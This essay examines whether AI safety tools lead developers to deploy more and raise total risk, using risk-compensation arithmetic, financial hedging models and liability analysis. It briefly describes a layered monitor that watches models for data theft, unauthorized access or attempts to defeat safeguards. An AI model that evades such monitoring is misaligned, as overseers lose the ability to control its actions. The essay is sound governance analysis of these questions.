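# Whether safety tools lead AI developers to deploy more and raise total risk

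## Risk per deployment and total risk

Companies that build advanced AI systems use safety tools, such as monitors, classifiers and evaluations, to reduce or measure the risk of using a system. If a tool works, each use of the system becomes safer. But a developer that trusts its tools may also release a more capable version, open it to more customers, or let it run for hours without a person checking its work. Economists call riskier or wider use in response to a safety improvement "risk compensation" or the "Peltzman effect", after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

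Nobody has settled whether safety tools lead AI developers to deploy more, or whether the effect is large enough to matter. Better tools would still reduce total harm if deployment rose only a little, though by less than a test of the tool alone would suggest. If deployment rose a great deal, total harm could increase even though each use is safer. A similar effect appears in a macroeconomic model in which people who can hedge their individual risks borrow more and the financial system becomes more fragile.

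Here, a deployment is one real-world use of an AI system, such as a conversation or a coding task. The scale of deployment covers the number of users and tasks, how capable the released system is, and how much autonomy people give it.

### What the tools do, and when

A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that sorts text or other data into categories. A classifier that screens requests to a chatbot might allow a question about how a virus spreads but block a request for help making the virus more contagious. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones.

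A monitor watches a system while it works, and may include classifiers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor with several layers. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the fragment of text a model produces at each step). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. According to OpenAI, the monitor uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Monitoring therefore makes each deployment safer but also more expensive,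 which slightly discourages developers from deploying more.

An evaluation does not lower risk by itself, but it changes what the developer believes about a model, so a good one can reduce deployment as easily as expand it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That result triggered a demand for stronger safeguards.

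Developers use these tools at several points in the decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by an organization that tests AI models, lists evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Before employees get the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can catch it when it does not. The company runs further tests and reviews the alerts from internal use before releasing the model to the public.

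Some of these reviews are explicit conditions for deployment. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Anthropic has similarly made release depend on a classifier. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company can improve its misuse classifiers.

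A gate of this kind holds back deployment while the classifier is weak and lets it go ahead once the classifier improves. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has acknowledged both effects, with its stricter evidence requirements slowing releases but giving it more confidence to proceed.

### Perceived risk and residual risk

Developers base their decisions on perceived risk, which is the risk per deployment they believe remains once the tool is in place. Some try to quantify it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to estimating the severity and probability of several kinds of harm before deployment, using evaluations, post-release monitoring and incident investigations. Everyone else is exposed to residual risk, which is the risk per deployment that actually remains. A classifier that blocks attacks lowers residual risk, but it lowers perceived risk only once the developer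 learns how well it works. An evaluation changes only perceived risk until someone acts on the result.

Total risk is the expected harm, or the chance of catastrophe, across all deployments. If the scale of use stayed the same, a safety tool would reduce total risk by some amount. Risk compensation is partial if it cancels some of that reduction, full if it cancels all of it, and more than full if total risk ends up higher than it was without the tool.

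Compensation is easy to confuse with crowding out, in which a developer does less safety work because someone else has done more. Suppose a nonprofit publishes an excellent free classifier. In a case of crowding out, a developer might adopt it, disband the team that was building its own, and keep serving the same customers with the same product. The risk per deployment would then fall by less than the nonprofit hoped. In a case of compensation, the developer might keep its team, use the new classifier as well, and start selling to customers it had previously considered too risky. The two can happen together, but they call for different remedies. A requirement to maintain safety staff, for example, would address only crowding out.

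A developer can compensate for a safety tool by deploying more only if concern about safety was holding its deployment down. Its restraint is the gap between what it deploys and what it would deploy if safety were no concern. A developer that already deploys as much as its chips and customers allow has no restraint to relax.

### The break-even point

Expected harm is the number of deployments times the risk of each. Take a system that performs ten million tasks a year, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful incident on each task. That gives 1,000 expected incidents. A tool that removes 90% of the risk leaves 100, as long as use stays the same. What happens after that depends on growth:

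| Situation | Tasks a year | Expected incidents | Share of the tool's gain cancelled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No tool | 10 million | 1,000 | – |
| Tool, same use | 10 million | 100 | 0% |
| Tool, fivefold growth | 50 million | 500 | 44% |
| Tool, tenfold growth | 100 million | 1,000 | 100% |
| Tool, twentyfold growth | 200 million | 2,000 | 211% |

The growth in the table should include only growth that the tool caused. If use would have risen fivefold anyway, because the product got cheaper or the company hired more salespeople, there would have been 5,000 incidents without the tool, so the tool prevented 4,500.

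In general, if a tool removes a share *s* of the risk per deployment, total risk returns to its original level when deployment grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). That factor is 2 for a tool that halves the risk and 100 for one that removes 99% of it.

The same condition can be stated as an elasticity, economists' measure of how strongly one quantity responds to another. If *N* is the number of deployments and *r* is the risk of each, expected harm is *H* = *N* × *r*. The elasticity of deployment with respect to perceived risk, *ε*, is roughly the percentage by which deployment rises when perceived risk falls by 1%. If perceived and residual risk fall by the same percentage, a 1% cut in risk changes *H* by about *ε* − 1 percent, so total risk falls only if *ε* is below one.

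For changes as large as those in the table, simple percentages are misleading, and the right measure is a ratio of logarithms. If deployment grows fivefold after a tenfold cut in risk per deployment, the ratio is ln 5 / ln 10, or about 0.7. If deployment grows twentyfold, the ratio is about 1.3.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that perceived and residual risk move together, but a developer that overrates its tool will expand by more than the real improvement warrants. It also assumes that new tasks are no riskier than old ones. If the developer only doubles the number of tasks after installing the 90% tool, but also gives the system enough autonomy to make each task five times as risky as it would be with the tool alone, 20 million tasks at a risk of 1 in 20,000 produce 1,000 incidents, the same total as before the tool. A count of tasks would show only modest growth and miss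 the risk added by autonomy.

Energy economists call this the rebound effect, or Jevons paradox. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient engines had raised Britain's coal consumption. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) lists improved efficiency and elastic demand as the conditions for a direct rebound, and argues that demand for computing power in AI reasoning models is virtually unbounded. Even if that is right, demand for AI could respond very little to safety tools if price or chip supply limits use.

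*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies the idea to automated evaluation in organizations, warns against treating the analogy as a law, because rebound depends on complementary costs, on substitution and on where one draws the boundary of the activity. The boundary matters a good deal for AI safety. In the twentyfold case, suppose all 190 million additional tasks moved from a rival whose system still causes one incident per 10,000 tasks. The safer developer's incidents would double from 1,000 to 2,000, but the two companies' combined incidents would fall from 20,000 to 2,000.

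Competition can also have the opposite effect. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents formal models of the tradeoff between safety and performance, notes that worrying levels of risk compensation can arise without competition, but that competition often exaggerates them. The elasticity for "AI safety tools" therefore probably differs between companies, and it may change from year to year within one company.

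### When more total risk is acceptable

Higher total risk is not necessarily a bad outcome, because benefits can grow by more than harm. Suppose each task is worth $1 and each incident does $5,000 of damage. Without the tool, ten million tasks produce $10 million of benefit and $5 million of harm. With the tool and twentyfold growth, they produce $200 million of benefit and $10 million of harm. Harm doubles, but the net gain rises from $5 million to $190 million. Most people would accept that trade, much as they accept that there are more plane crashes with safe airliners than there would be if everyone were too afraid to fly.

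The case is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. If the developer and its customers receive the $200 million in benefits while the $10 million in harm falls on hospitals that criminals attack with the system's help, the hospitals were better off before the safety tool existed. The developer and its customers could compensate the hospitals and still come out far ahead, but the net benefit doesn't guarantee that they will. A developer that ignores such losses will also keep expanding deployment after the harm from one more task exceeds its benefit.

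The answer changes more when the harm is irreversible. Suppose each task carries a one in a billion chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that these chances are independent, which they would not be if a single cause could produce failures across many deployments. Ten million tasks then give a total chance of about 1%. The tool cuts this to 0.1%, but twentyfold growth in the number of tasks raises it to 2%. A society that expands use too slowly can still get most of the missed benefits later, but it cannot do so after the catastrophe, so the benefit of one more year's use has to be weighed against the risk of losing everything that would have come afterwards.

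The philosophy paper *AI Safety* (2024) gives an extreme version of this argument, using the example of a rock climber. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls, and the fall from that height kills her. Similarly, if an AI system keeps growing more powerful, its failure does more harm the more powerful it is when it fails, and safety measures only postpone the first failure, then those measures make things worse. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumption that failure is inevitable is the weak point.

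Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that the right choices can make those risks very small, though not zero. But even a small annual risk can add up. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century. If the annual chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. The total risk of irreversible harm therefore depends on whether safety improves fast enough, and for long enough, to outpace the growth in what developers deploy.

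### What could measure the response

Whether a safety tool raises total risk depends on how much it changes deployment, which no single kind of evidence can establish. Formal models can show the conditions under which the elasticity of deployment exceeds one, but not whether those conditions hold. Field studies in areas such as road safety record how people behave when the stakes are real, but a driver with better brakes faces a very different decision from a company considering a product launch. These studies also have to run long enough, because people take time to notice that something has become safer. A study that stops early will measure the drop in risk but miss the change in behavior.

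Researchers can isolate a safeguard's effect on how much people delegate to an AI system by showing it to some people and hiding it from others. These experiments are usually short and have low stakes. Usage data cover what people do over months, but systems also become more capable and cheaper in that time, so it is hard to tell whether people use them more because they trust the safeguards or because the systems are more useful. Records of release decisions are the most direct evidence of how developers behave. They can show that a company held a model back until a classifier improved, as Anthropic did, but they rarely show what the company would have released if the classifier had never existed.

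## A financial model in which hedging makes the system more fragile

The comparison with finance draws on Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014). They wanted to explain how a financial system can cope well with most bad news but still occasionally fall into a deep crisis. Part of their answer concerns hedging, which means buying protection against a loss through insurance or a similar contract.

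### Experts, households and capital

The economy has two groups, experts and households. "Experts" can represent productive businesses and the banks that fund them. Both groups can own capital, meaning machines, buildings and other productive assets, but experts produce more with it. In the main numerical example, a unit of capital produces 0.11 units of output a year when an expert owns it and 0.07 when a household does.

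Experts have to borrow from households to own as much capital as they want. Households lend to any solvent expert at 5% a year. In the simplest version of the model, experts cannot sell shares to households, a restriction usually justified on the grounds that owners who have sold most of a business have less reason to run it well. Each expert therefore bears all the gains and losses on their capital, and their net worth (assets minus debts) absorbs the losses. An expert whose net worth reaches zero must sell everything and drop out.

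The amount of capital *k* that an expert holds changes from moment to moment according to

d*k*/*k* = (investment − depreciation) d*t* + *σ* d*Z*.

The last term is a random shock, d*Z*, multiplied by its volatility *σ*, which is 10% in the main example. A negative shock might be news that a whole class of machines will produce less than people expected. Every expert receives the same shock at the same time, so they cannot remove it by insuring one another. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call *σ* exogenous risk because it comes from outside the financial system.

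How much a shock hurts an expert depends on leverage, the ratio of the expert's assets to net worth. An expert with $100 of capital and $80 of debt has a net worth of $20, so their leverage is 5. If the capital loses 1% of its value, the expert loses 5% of their net worth.

Experts could avoid this danger by saving until they no longer needed to borrow, but they are too impatient. They discount the future at 6% a year, while households discount it at 5%. Experts still keep some wealth in the business because it lets them buy capital cheaply in a crisis. This advantage shrinks as their wealth grows, and once a dollar in the business is worth no more to them than a dollar spent today, they start paying themselves.

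In the main example, payouts start when experts own about 47% of the economy's wealth. They hold all the capital at that point, so their leverage is 1/0.47, or about 2.1. The economy tends to drift back to this level, called the stochastic steady state. Experts therefore choose the size of their buffer, and anything that makes borrowing cheaper or safer can lead them to choose a smaller one.

### From losses to falling prices

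Near the steady state, small losses do little harm. Experts reduce their payouts and keep their capital, so the price of capital barely moves. But payouts cannot fall below zero, so after a long run of bad shocks, experts have to reduce their risk by selling capital to households, who pay less for it because they produce less with it. The lower price reduces the net worth of every expert who still holds capital, which leads to more sales. Prices start to fall before any of these sales, because experts anticipate that they may happen.

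Suppose a shock destroys 1% of the capital. If leverage is *x*, experts lose *x*% of their net worth, and their share of total wealth falls by about (*x* − 1)%. Call the resulting fall in the price of capital *φ*%. That fall is a new loss, which lowers the price by a further *φ* × *φ*%, and so on. The total loss in the value of capital is

1 + *φ* + *φ*² + … = 1/(1 − *φ*) percent.

The size of *φ* is (*x* − 1) times the elasticity of the price with respect to experts' share of wealth. If that elasticity is 0.2, a leverage of 3 gives a *φ* of 0.4 and turns the 1% loss into a loss of 1.67%. A leverage of 4 gives a *φ* of 0.6 and a loss of 2.5%.

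Brunnermeier and Sannikov call the additional price volatility endogenous risk because it comes from people's reactions to the shock. In the main example, it adds at most 6.64 percentage points to the 10% that comes from outside, which corresponds to a *φ* of about 0.4. Recovery can also be slow. The economy spends most of its time either near the steady state or in a slump where households hold much of the capital and experts have little wealth to buy it back with.

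### What happens when experts insure one another

To study hedging, Brunnermeier and Sannikov add a second kind of risk, which economists call idiosyncratic. Individual experts occasionally and suddenly lose some capital, as if a warehouse had burned down. These losses are independent across experts and cancel out in the economy as a whole.

A large enough loss leaves the expert unable to repay. The lender cannot tell whether the expert lost the capital or stole it, so it pays for an investigation, at a cost proportional to the expert's total assets. The lender charges enough interest to cover both the debts it expects to go unpaid and the expected cost of investigations. Covering unpaid debts costs the expert nothing on average, because the extra interest equals the debt the expert is expected not to repay. The investigations are pure waste, and experts pay for them through the higher interest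 rate.

In the numerical example, this verification cost adds *ξ*(*x* − 1) to the cost of each dollar borrowed. With *ξ* at 0.01, an expert with a leverage of 2 borrows one dollar per dollar of net worth and pays an extra cent a year. At a leverage of 3, the expert borrows two dollars and pays an extra two cents on each, or four cents in all. At a leverage of 5, the total is 16 cents.

This cost would restrain experts even if there were no common shocks at all. In that case the authors' equations reduce to

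*x*² = 1 + (*ρ* − *r*)/*ξ*,

where *ρ* − *r* is the gap between the experts' and the households' discount rates. With a gap of 0.01 and *ξ* at 0.01, experts choose a leverage of √2, or about 1.41. If *ξ* fell to 0.005, they would choose 1.73, and as *ξ* approaches zero, their leverage grows without limit.

If the experts can insure one another, the group can cover any member's loss without charging a premium for risk, because their individual losses cancel out. Every expert then insures fully (Proposition V.1 of the paper). Their debt becomes safe, so lenders have nothing to investigate and the verification cost disappears. The economy behaves exactly as it did before Brunnermeier and Sannikov added the individual losses. Experts can also trade contracts on the common shock, but that changes nothing, because any risk one expert sheds is taken on by another.

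The table below gives steady-state leverage, calculated from the wealth shares that Brunnermeier and Sannikov report with and without the verification cost.

| Volatility of the common shock | Leverage with the verification cost (*ξ* = 0.01) | Leverage with full insurance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.40 | 2.14 |
| 5% | 1.41 | 3.04 |
| 1% | 1.41 | 6.37 |
| 0.1% | 1.41 | 10.06 |

The verification cost keeps leverage near 1.4, however small the common shocks are. Once insurance removes this cost, only fear of a crisis restrains experts, and that fear weakens as common shocks get smaller. Insurance therefore raises leverage by about half when common volatility is 10%, but more than quadruples it when common volatility is 1%.

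Endogenous risk rises as well. In the example, solved with *ξ* at 0, 0.01 and 0.02, crises were most volatile with no verification cost. More expensive borrowing leads experts to build larger buffers before a downturn and keeps the price of capital lower in good times, so it has less far to fall. In the example, these effects outweighed the greater difficulty of getting funds in a downturn.

Proposition V.1 proves only that the insured economy is equivalent to one without individual losses. The evidence that this economy is less stable comes from numerical solutions with particular parameter values, which show that hedging can increase fragility but not that it always does.

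Greater fragility also does not always mean greater harm. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, insurance ends wasteful investigations and raises investment. They conclude that it may still reduce welfare if crises spill over into parts of the economy the model leaves out, such as the labor market. They also conclude that insurance always improves welfare if regulation keeps buffers adequate as well.

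The experts make no mistakes in this argument. They know how likely crises are and how much damage their leverage can do to them, so perceived risk equals residual risk. But each expert is too small to affect the price of capital, so it ignores how its own sales add to everyone else's losses, and better information would not change that.

Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (2012) offer a rival model. As Brunnermeier and Sannikov describe it, people in that model ignore the possibility of certain bad events, and financial innovation again goes together with higher leverage. Recognizing those events could help by giving people a reason to borrow less.

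### What happens when common risk falls

The same paper is better known for the "volatility paradox", a result that does not involve hedging. When common outside shocks become smaller, experts respond by holding thinner buffers, and the endogenous risk in a crisis does not go away.

Brunnermeier and Sannikov reduced *σ* from 10% to 0.1% in the version without verification costs. In the table, capital is misallocated when households hold some of it, because experts would produce more with it. The times in the last row are in years if one reads the model's interest rates as annual.

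| Volatility of the common shock | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum endogenous risk | 6.64% | 6.69% | 6.51% | 6.36% | 6.33% |
| Share of time with misallocated capital | 14.16% | 6.8% | 3.35% | 3.12% | 3.14% |
| Share of time with households holding over half the capital | 6.74% | 2.15% | 0.47% | 0.28% | 0.31% |
| Expected time from the steady state to the first sales to households | 24.2 | 31.8 | 26.4 | 9.4 | 3.1 |

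Making the outside shocks a hundred times smaller hardly changes maximum endogenous risk. But it cuts the share of time with misallocated capital from 14.16% to about 3%, and severe misallocation becomes rare. Total volatility at the worst moment also falls, from about 16.6% to 6.4%, because the outside shocks now add almost nothing to it.

Most of the benefit comes from the first reductions in *σ*. Halving *σ* from 10% to 5% roughly halves the time the economy spends with misallocated capital, while the tenfold cut from 1% to 0.1% barely changes it. After that last cut, the economy also moves from the steady state to its first sales much sooner, because experts have reduced their buffers so much that even tiny shocks can use them up.

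Endogenous risk persists because it depends mainly on how far the price of capital could fall. In earlier models of this kind, everyone knew that the economy would recover after a shock, so a small discount was enough to attract buyers. In this model, nobody knows whether the price will recover or keep falling until households hold all the capital. When Brunnermeier and Sannikov made households less productive, which lowered the worst possible price, maximum endogenous risk rose significantly.

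In a version of the model where both groups are risk-averse, the jump in volatility when experts start selling to households was still larger with a *σ* of 5% than with 10%. *Tackling the volatility paradox*, which uses data on firms in 50 countries over more than 30 years, offers some empirical support. It reports findings in line with key predictions of recent models, but it studies how long one firm's losses keep raising risk in the financial system, not the effect of hedging.

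The hedging result is closer to the question about safety tools than the volatility paradox is, because it involves a tool that removes one kind of risk and people who respond by increasing their exposure to another. The volatility paradox does not prove that making things safer makes them more dangerous, since the results in the main example are mixed. Lowering common risk reduces the time the economy spends with misallocated capital, but maximum endogenous risk barely changes, and at very low volatility experts start selling to households much sooner.

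### Whether experts could sell the common risk

An obvious objection is that experts should also insure against the common shock. They cannot insure one another against it, but households could take some of the risk. For example, experts could sign a contract that pays them when the whole market falls and costs them money when it rises.

Di Tella (2012), in *Uncertainty Shocks and Balance Sheet Recessions*, showed that if such contracts exist, an expert can buy a lot of capital without also taking on a lot of common risk. Experts and households then share the common shock in proportion to their wealth, so a bad shock still reduces output but no longer hits experts disproportionately. The loop from losses to lower prices disappears. The contracts can be as simple as trades in a market index.

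Brunnermeier and Sannikov accept that the instability in their model depends on some common risk that experts cannot hedge. Their hedging result therefore holds only if experts can insure against individual losses but not against the shared one.

However, Di Tella also found that experts choose not to insure against a sudden rise in idiosyncratic risk that affects all of them. Because experts have to keep part of the risk of their own business, they become less willing to hold capital, and its price falls. That makes a dollar more useful to them in the downturn, which is a reason to buy insurance. But experts also need more wealth to live equally well in good times, when returns are low. If they are more than moderately risk-averse (a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1), the second effect is stronger, and they deliberately take on more of the common risk. Di Tella cites research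 suggesting that real banks behave somewhat like this, using derivatives to increase their exposure rather than reduce it.

Di Tella's version suggests a more favorable view of hedging. There, the trouble starts when idiosyncratic risk that experts cannot shed rises. If they could insure it fully, as they do in Proposition V.1, the rise would seem to have no effect. Whether such insurance stabilizes or destabilizes an economy could then depend on which shocks matter most.

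Duncan, De Camargo Mainente and Nolan (2025), in *Monetary and financial policy with privately optimal risk taking*, describe another way for common risk to end up with borrowers even though anyone can trade it. In their "paradox of safety", households become more risk-averse and buy assets that hold their value in a recession. In the model, entrepreneurs, who already carry debt, take the other side of those trades. When a recession comes, they lose a larger share of their net worth and their leverage jumps. Higher leverage raises the cost of production, so they hire fewer people and output falls further.

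For a range of plausible parameter values, greater caution among households makes both output and their own consumption more volatile. A standard formula, due to the economist Robert Lucas, puts the cost of business cycles at roughly

½ × risk aversion × variance of consumption,

as a fraction of consumption. In Lucas's calculation the variance is fixed, so doubling risk aversion doubles the cost. In the model of Duncan and colleagues the variance rises as well, and the cost more than doubles.

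This result doesn't confirm Proposition V.1, because it comes from a change in how much households want safety, not from a better way to hedge idiosyncratic risk. But it gives less reason to expect that opening a market for common risk would be enough to spread that risk widely. If the most cautious people use the market to get rid of their risk, those with the smallest buffers may end up holding it.

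### Panics, and how much idiosyncratic risk to remove

*Risky low-volatility environments and the stability paradox* (Mendo, 2020) starts from the limitation of the volatility paradox described above. In this related model, too, when outside shocks are smaller, the system amplifies them more, but not enough to cancel the direct benefit, so ordinary fluctuations become milder or stay the same. Mendo argues that the real danger comes from panics, which earlier versions of the model left out.

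A panic is a sudden, general fear that experts cannot repay their debts. If everyone acts on it, the price of capital drops to what households would pay if they had to hold all of it. The fear comes true if experts are insolvent at that price. Suppose an expert has $100 of capital and a panic would reduce its value by 30%, the largest fall in Mendo's numerical example, to $70. An expert who owes $60 could still repay it, so the panic passes, but one who owes $75 could not, and creditors would lose about 7%.

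Calmer conditions increase this danger because experts borrow more and the price of capital starts higher, leaving it further to fall. Mendo finds long stretches in which output grows as steadily as it would with perfect financial markets, even though the economy is vulnerable to a collapse. Someone who judged safety by recent volatility would miss the danger. Reducing outside shocks lowers overall instability at first, but once the shocks are small, reducing them further raises it. Mendo calls this the stability paradox.

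The model relies heavily on the assumption that an expert who stays safe while the others take risks faces a prohibitive penalty. Mendo justifies this by noting that fund managers who underperform for years tend to lose their jobs. Without that assumption, some experts might hold back and wait for the crash.

The argument depends less on the assumption that common risk cannot be traded. Mendo adds derivatives on common risk in the *Internet Appendix* to *Risky low-volatility environments and the stability paradox* and finds that the danger of a panic still has no effect on the price of capital or on who holds it, as long as experts cannot offload all of their risk.

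Brunnermeier and Sannikov conjectured that their model has only one equilibrium, in which experts' share of wealth determines prices. *Rational Sentiments and Financial Frictions* (Khorrami and Mendo, 2024) found that popular models of imperfect risk sharing also have equilibria in which beliefs about volatility are self-fulfilling. Crises can then start suddenly, without any earlier change in who owns what, so large buffers would be a less reliable sign of safety than the original model implies.

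Mendo's paper also contains the closest parallel to the hedging result. It compares economies that differ only in how much idiosyncratic risk experts face. In this case there are no defaults from individual losses and no investigations, and experts hold back only because they dislike the risk. When they face more idiosyncratic risk, they borrow less, so common shocks are amplified less and panics are less of a threat. Hedging that risk away has the opposite effect, as in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, although experts in that model hold back for a different reason.

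But Mendo also counts idiosyncratic fluctuations as part of total instability, which is again U-shaped. Removing idiosyncratic risk makes the economy more stable and raises average output when that risk is high, but does the opposite when it is already low. Mendo's numbers are illustrations, not estimates, so they can't be used to locate the turning point in a real economy.

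## How an AI developer's exposure differs from a bank's

In the finance model, experts limit their risk because they lose their own money when capital falls in value. Much of the harm from an AI failure would fall on people other than the developer. The developer may therefore be less cautious to begin with, so a safety tool would have less caution to reduce. The comparison is imperfect in other ways too.

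| Finance model | Closest counterpart in AI development | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Capital an expert holds | Deployments a developer runs | One expert's capital must come from another owner or from new investment, while software copies cheaply |
| Idiosyncratic jumps, such as a warehouse fire | Failures confined to one deployment | The fire destroys the expert's own property, while an AI failure often harms customers or outsiders |
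| Common shock | Shared failures | The shock comes from outside, while the developer's own model can cause a shared failure |
| Insurance among experts | Safety tools | Insurance spreads losses, while a safety tool can prevent them |
| Verification cost of borrowing | Costs of approval, incident handling, insurance and lost trust | The verification cost always rises with leverage, while some AI costs stay fixed |
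| Net worth | Spare review capacity, staged access and the ability to roll back | Losses use up net worth, while a review team can recover after an incident |
| Forced sales and falling prices | None evident | Withdrawing one model does not make other models more dangerous |

Staged access means giving a system to a small group of users before everyone else. Rolling back means restoring an earlier version.

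### Buffers without forced sales

Insurance leads experts to borrow more but does not prevent the losses it covers. A good classifier prevents failures, so deployment has to grow a lot before it cancels the gain. For the failures a tool catches, extra deployment is therefore less likely to cancel the whole gain than the finance model suggests. The analogy is closer for failures the tool misses, because the developer deploys more and the tool does nothing to reduce them.

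The effect of making safety work cheaper also depends on whether its cost grows with use. A safety review of a new model may cost about the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million use it. Making that review cheaper encourages the developer to release more models, but gives it no reason to serve more users with each one. The cost of having people check alerts does grow with use, so it is closer to the verification cost.

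Suppose a team can check 1,000 alerts a day. The developer's system performs 5 million tasks a day and raises 200 alerts per million tasks, or 1,000 in total, so the team is fully occupied. A more accurate classifier cuts the rate to 50 per million, and the developer expands to 20 million tasks a day with the same team. If a hidden flaw then triggers alerts in 1% of one day's tasks, the team faces 200,000 alerts, or 200 days of work. Before the expansion, the same flaw would have produced 50,000 alerts, or 50 days of work. The developer has become more leveraged because it runs four times as many tasks with the same capacity to check alerts, even though its staff are no busier on a normal day.

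A developer can shut down a system much faster than an expert can rebuild lost wealth. Good rollback makes a large deployment less fragile than a highly leveraged bank, although it can't undo harm that has already happened, such as the theft of medical records.

In the finance model, forced sales lower prices, which forces more sales. This loop has no evident counterpart among AI developers. When one developer withdraws a model, its rivals may gain customers. Public trust is the closest equivalent to a shared price. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic warned before its stock market listing that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt Anthropic, even if its own models were not responsible.

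A feedback loop would also require lost trust to cause more incidents. That could happen if a company with large computing bills responded to falling revenue by cutting safety staff or rushing out its next model, but this is conjecture.

Without the feedback loop, additional deployments don't automatically amplify one another's losses, so deploying more in response to safety tools is less likely to raise total risk. But developers also lack the fear of a crisis that restrains fully insured experts, so they will hold back only if they have something else to lose.

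### Liability and the judgment-proof problem

A developer whose system causes harm may have to pay damages, but under limited liability its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Once damages exceed what the company can pay, a bigger disaster costs shareholders nothing extra. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". For example, damages of $50 billion and $500 billion would both bankrupt a company that has $50 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prefer the smaller disaster.

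*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence of this problem from environmental liability. One complication is that a company close to bankruptcy effectively bears only part of the cost of its precautions, because the money it spends on them might otherwise have gone to victims. This effect matters less for improbable disasters, which are what worry people most about AI.

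To see which AI companies were judgment-proof, Trout considered a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, but many startups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to pay by raising more money.

Anthropic has since become much richer. It has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so a $20 billion judgment would take about 15% of that. But it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and a trillion-dollar catastrophe would still be far beyond its means. In the extreme case of an existential catastrophe, Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, few if any parties would be left to hold accountable.

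Limited liability can also make a bad gamble attractive to a company's owners. Michael Jensen and William Meckling analyzed this risk-shifting in their 1976 paper *Theory of the Firm*. Suppose a company owes lenders $100 million and can choose between two projects. One pays $120 million for certain, and the other has an equal chance of paying $200 million or nothing. The gamble is worth less on average, but it gives the owners an average of $50 million instead of $20 million, because the lenders take the loss if it fails.

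Lenders can foresee the danger a company's owners create, so they charge more interest or restrict what the company may do, and the owners end up paying for that danger. But people harmed by an AI system usually have no contract with its developer, so they have no chance to set terms.

Expected future profits discourage risk-shifting, since a bankrupt company loses them. Trout notes that the simple theory of judgment-proof companies omits this effect, and argues that other distortions, including the race for market share, matter at least as much in AI.

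A company that escapes most of the loss from incidents may expand little in response to a safety tool, because it may already be holding back little. Suppose a developer earns $1 on its most profitable task, and the profit on each additional task falls steadily to zero at 100 million tasks a year. Each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident that does $5,000 of harm, so expected harm is 50 cents per task. The developer expands until the profit on one more task equals the harm it expects to pay for. A tool then removes 90% of incidents.

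| Share of harm the developer pays for | Tasks before | Tasks after | Incidents before | Incidents after | Share of the tool's gain cancelled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 50 million | 95 million | 5,000 | 950 | 10% |
| One tenth | 95 million | 99.5 million | 9,500 | 995 | 0.5% |

The developer that pays for only a tenth of the harm barely changes how much it deploys when it gets the safety tool, but it causes more incidents, both before and after, than a developer that pays for more of the harm. When a developer shows little risk compensation, it may therefore be because it was never very careful.

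However, the tool can raise the risk of catastrophe if a developer pays for ordinary incidents but could never pay for a catastrophe. Suppose each task also carries a one in ten billion chance of catastrophe, which the tool does not reduce. A developer that pays for all ordinary harm still grows from 50 million to 95 million tasks, and the annual chance of catastrophe rises from 0.5% to 0.95%. This is the closest parallel to the hedging result, because the tool removes the cost that was limiting deployment and the developer takes on more of a risk it mostly doesn't pay for.

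### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance could restore some of a judgment-proof company's incentive to be careful. The company would have to pay premiums for losses it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy, and it could lower those premiums by taking more care. But insured companies also have less reason to prevent losses, which economists call moral hazard.

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers do enough to outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can leave part of each loss with the policyholder, base premiums on individual risk, inspect companies' precautions, and refuse coverage when those precautions are inadequate. They can also pay for research, as American car insurers do by jointly funding an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

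Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a developer that fixes the problem gains an advantage over its rivals. Reducing a rare catastrophic risk brings no such dependable reward. Trout thinks insurers would reduce such risks effectively only under a carefully designed mandate that focuses on catastrophes, encourages a specialized or jointly owned insurer, and stops developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

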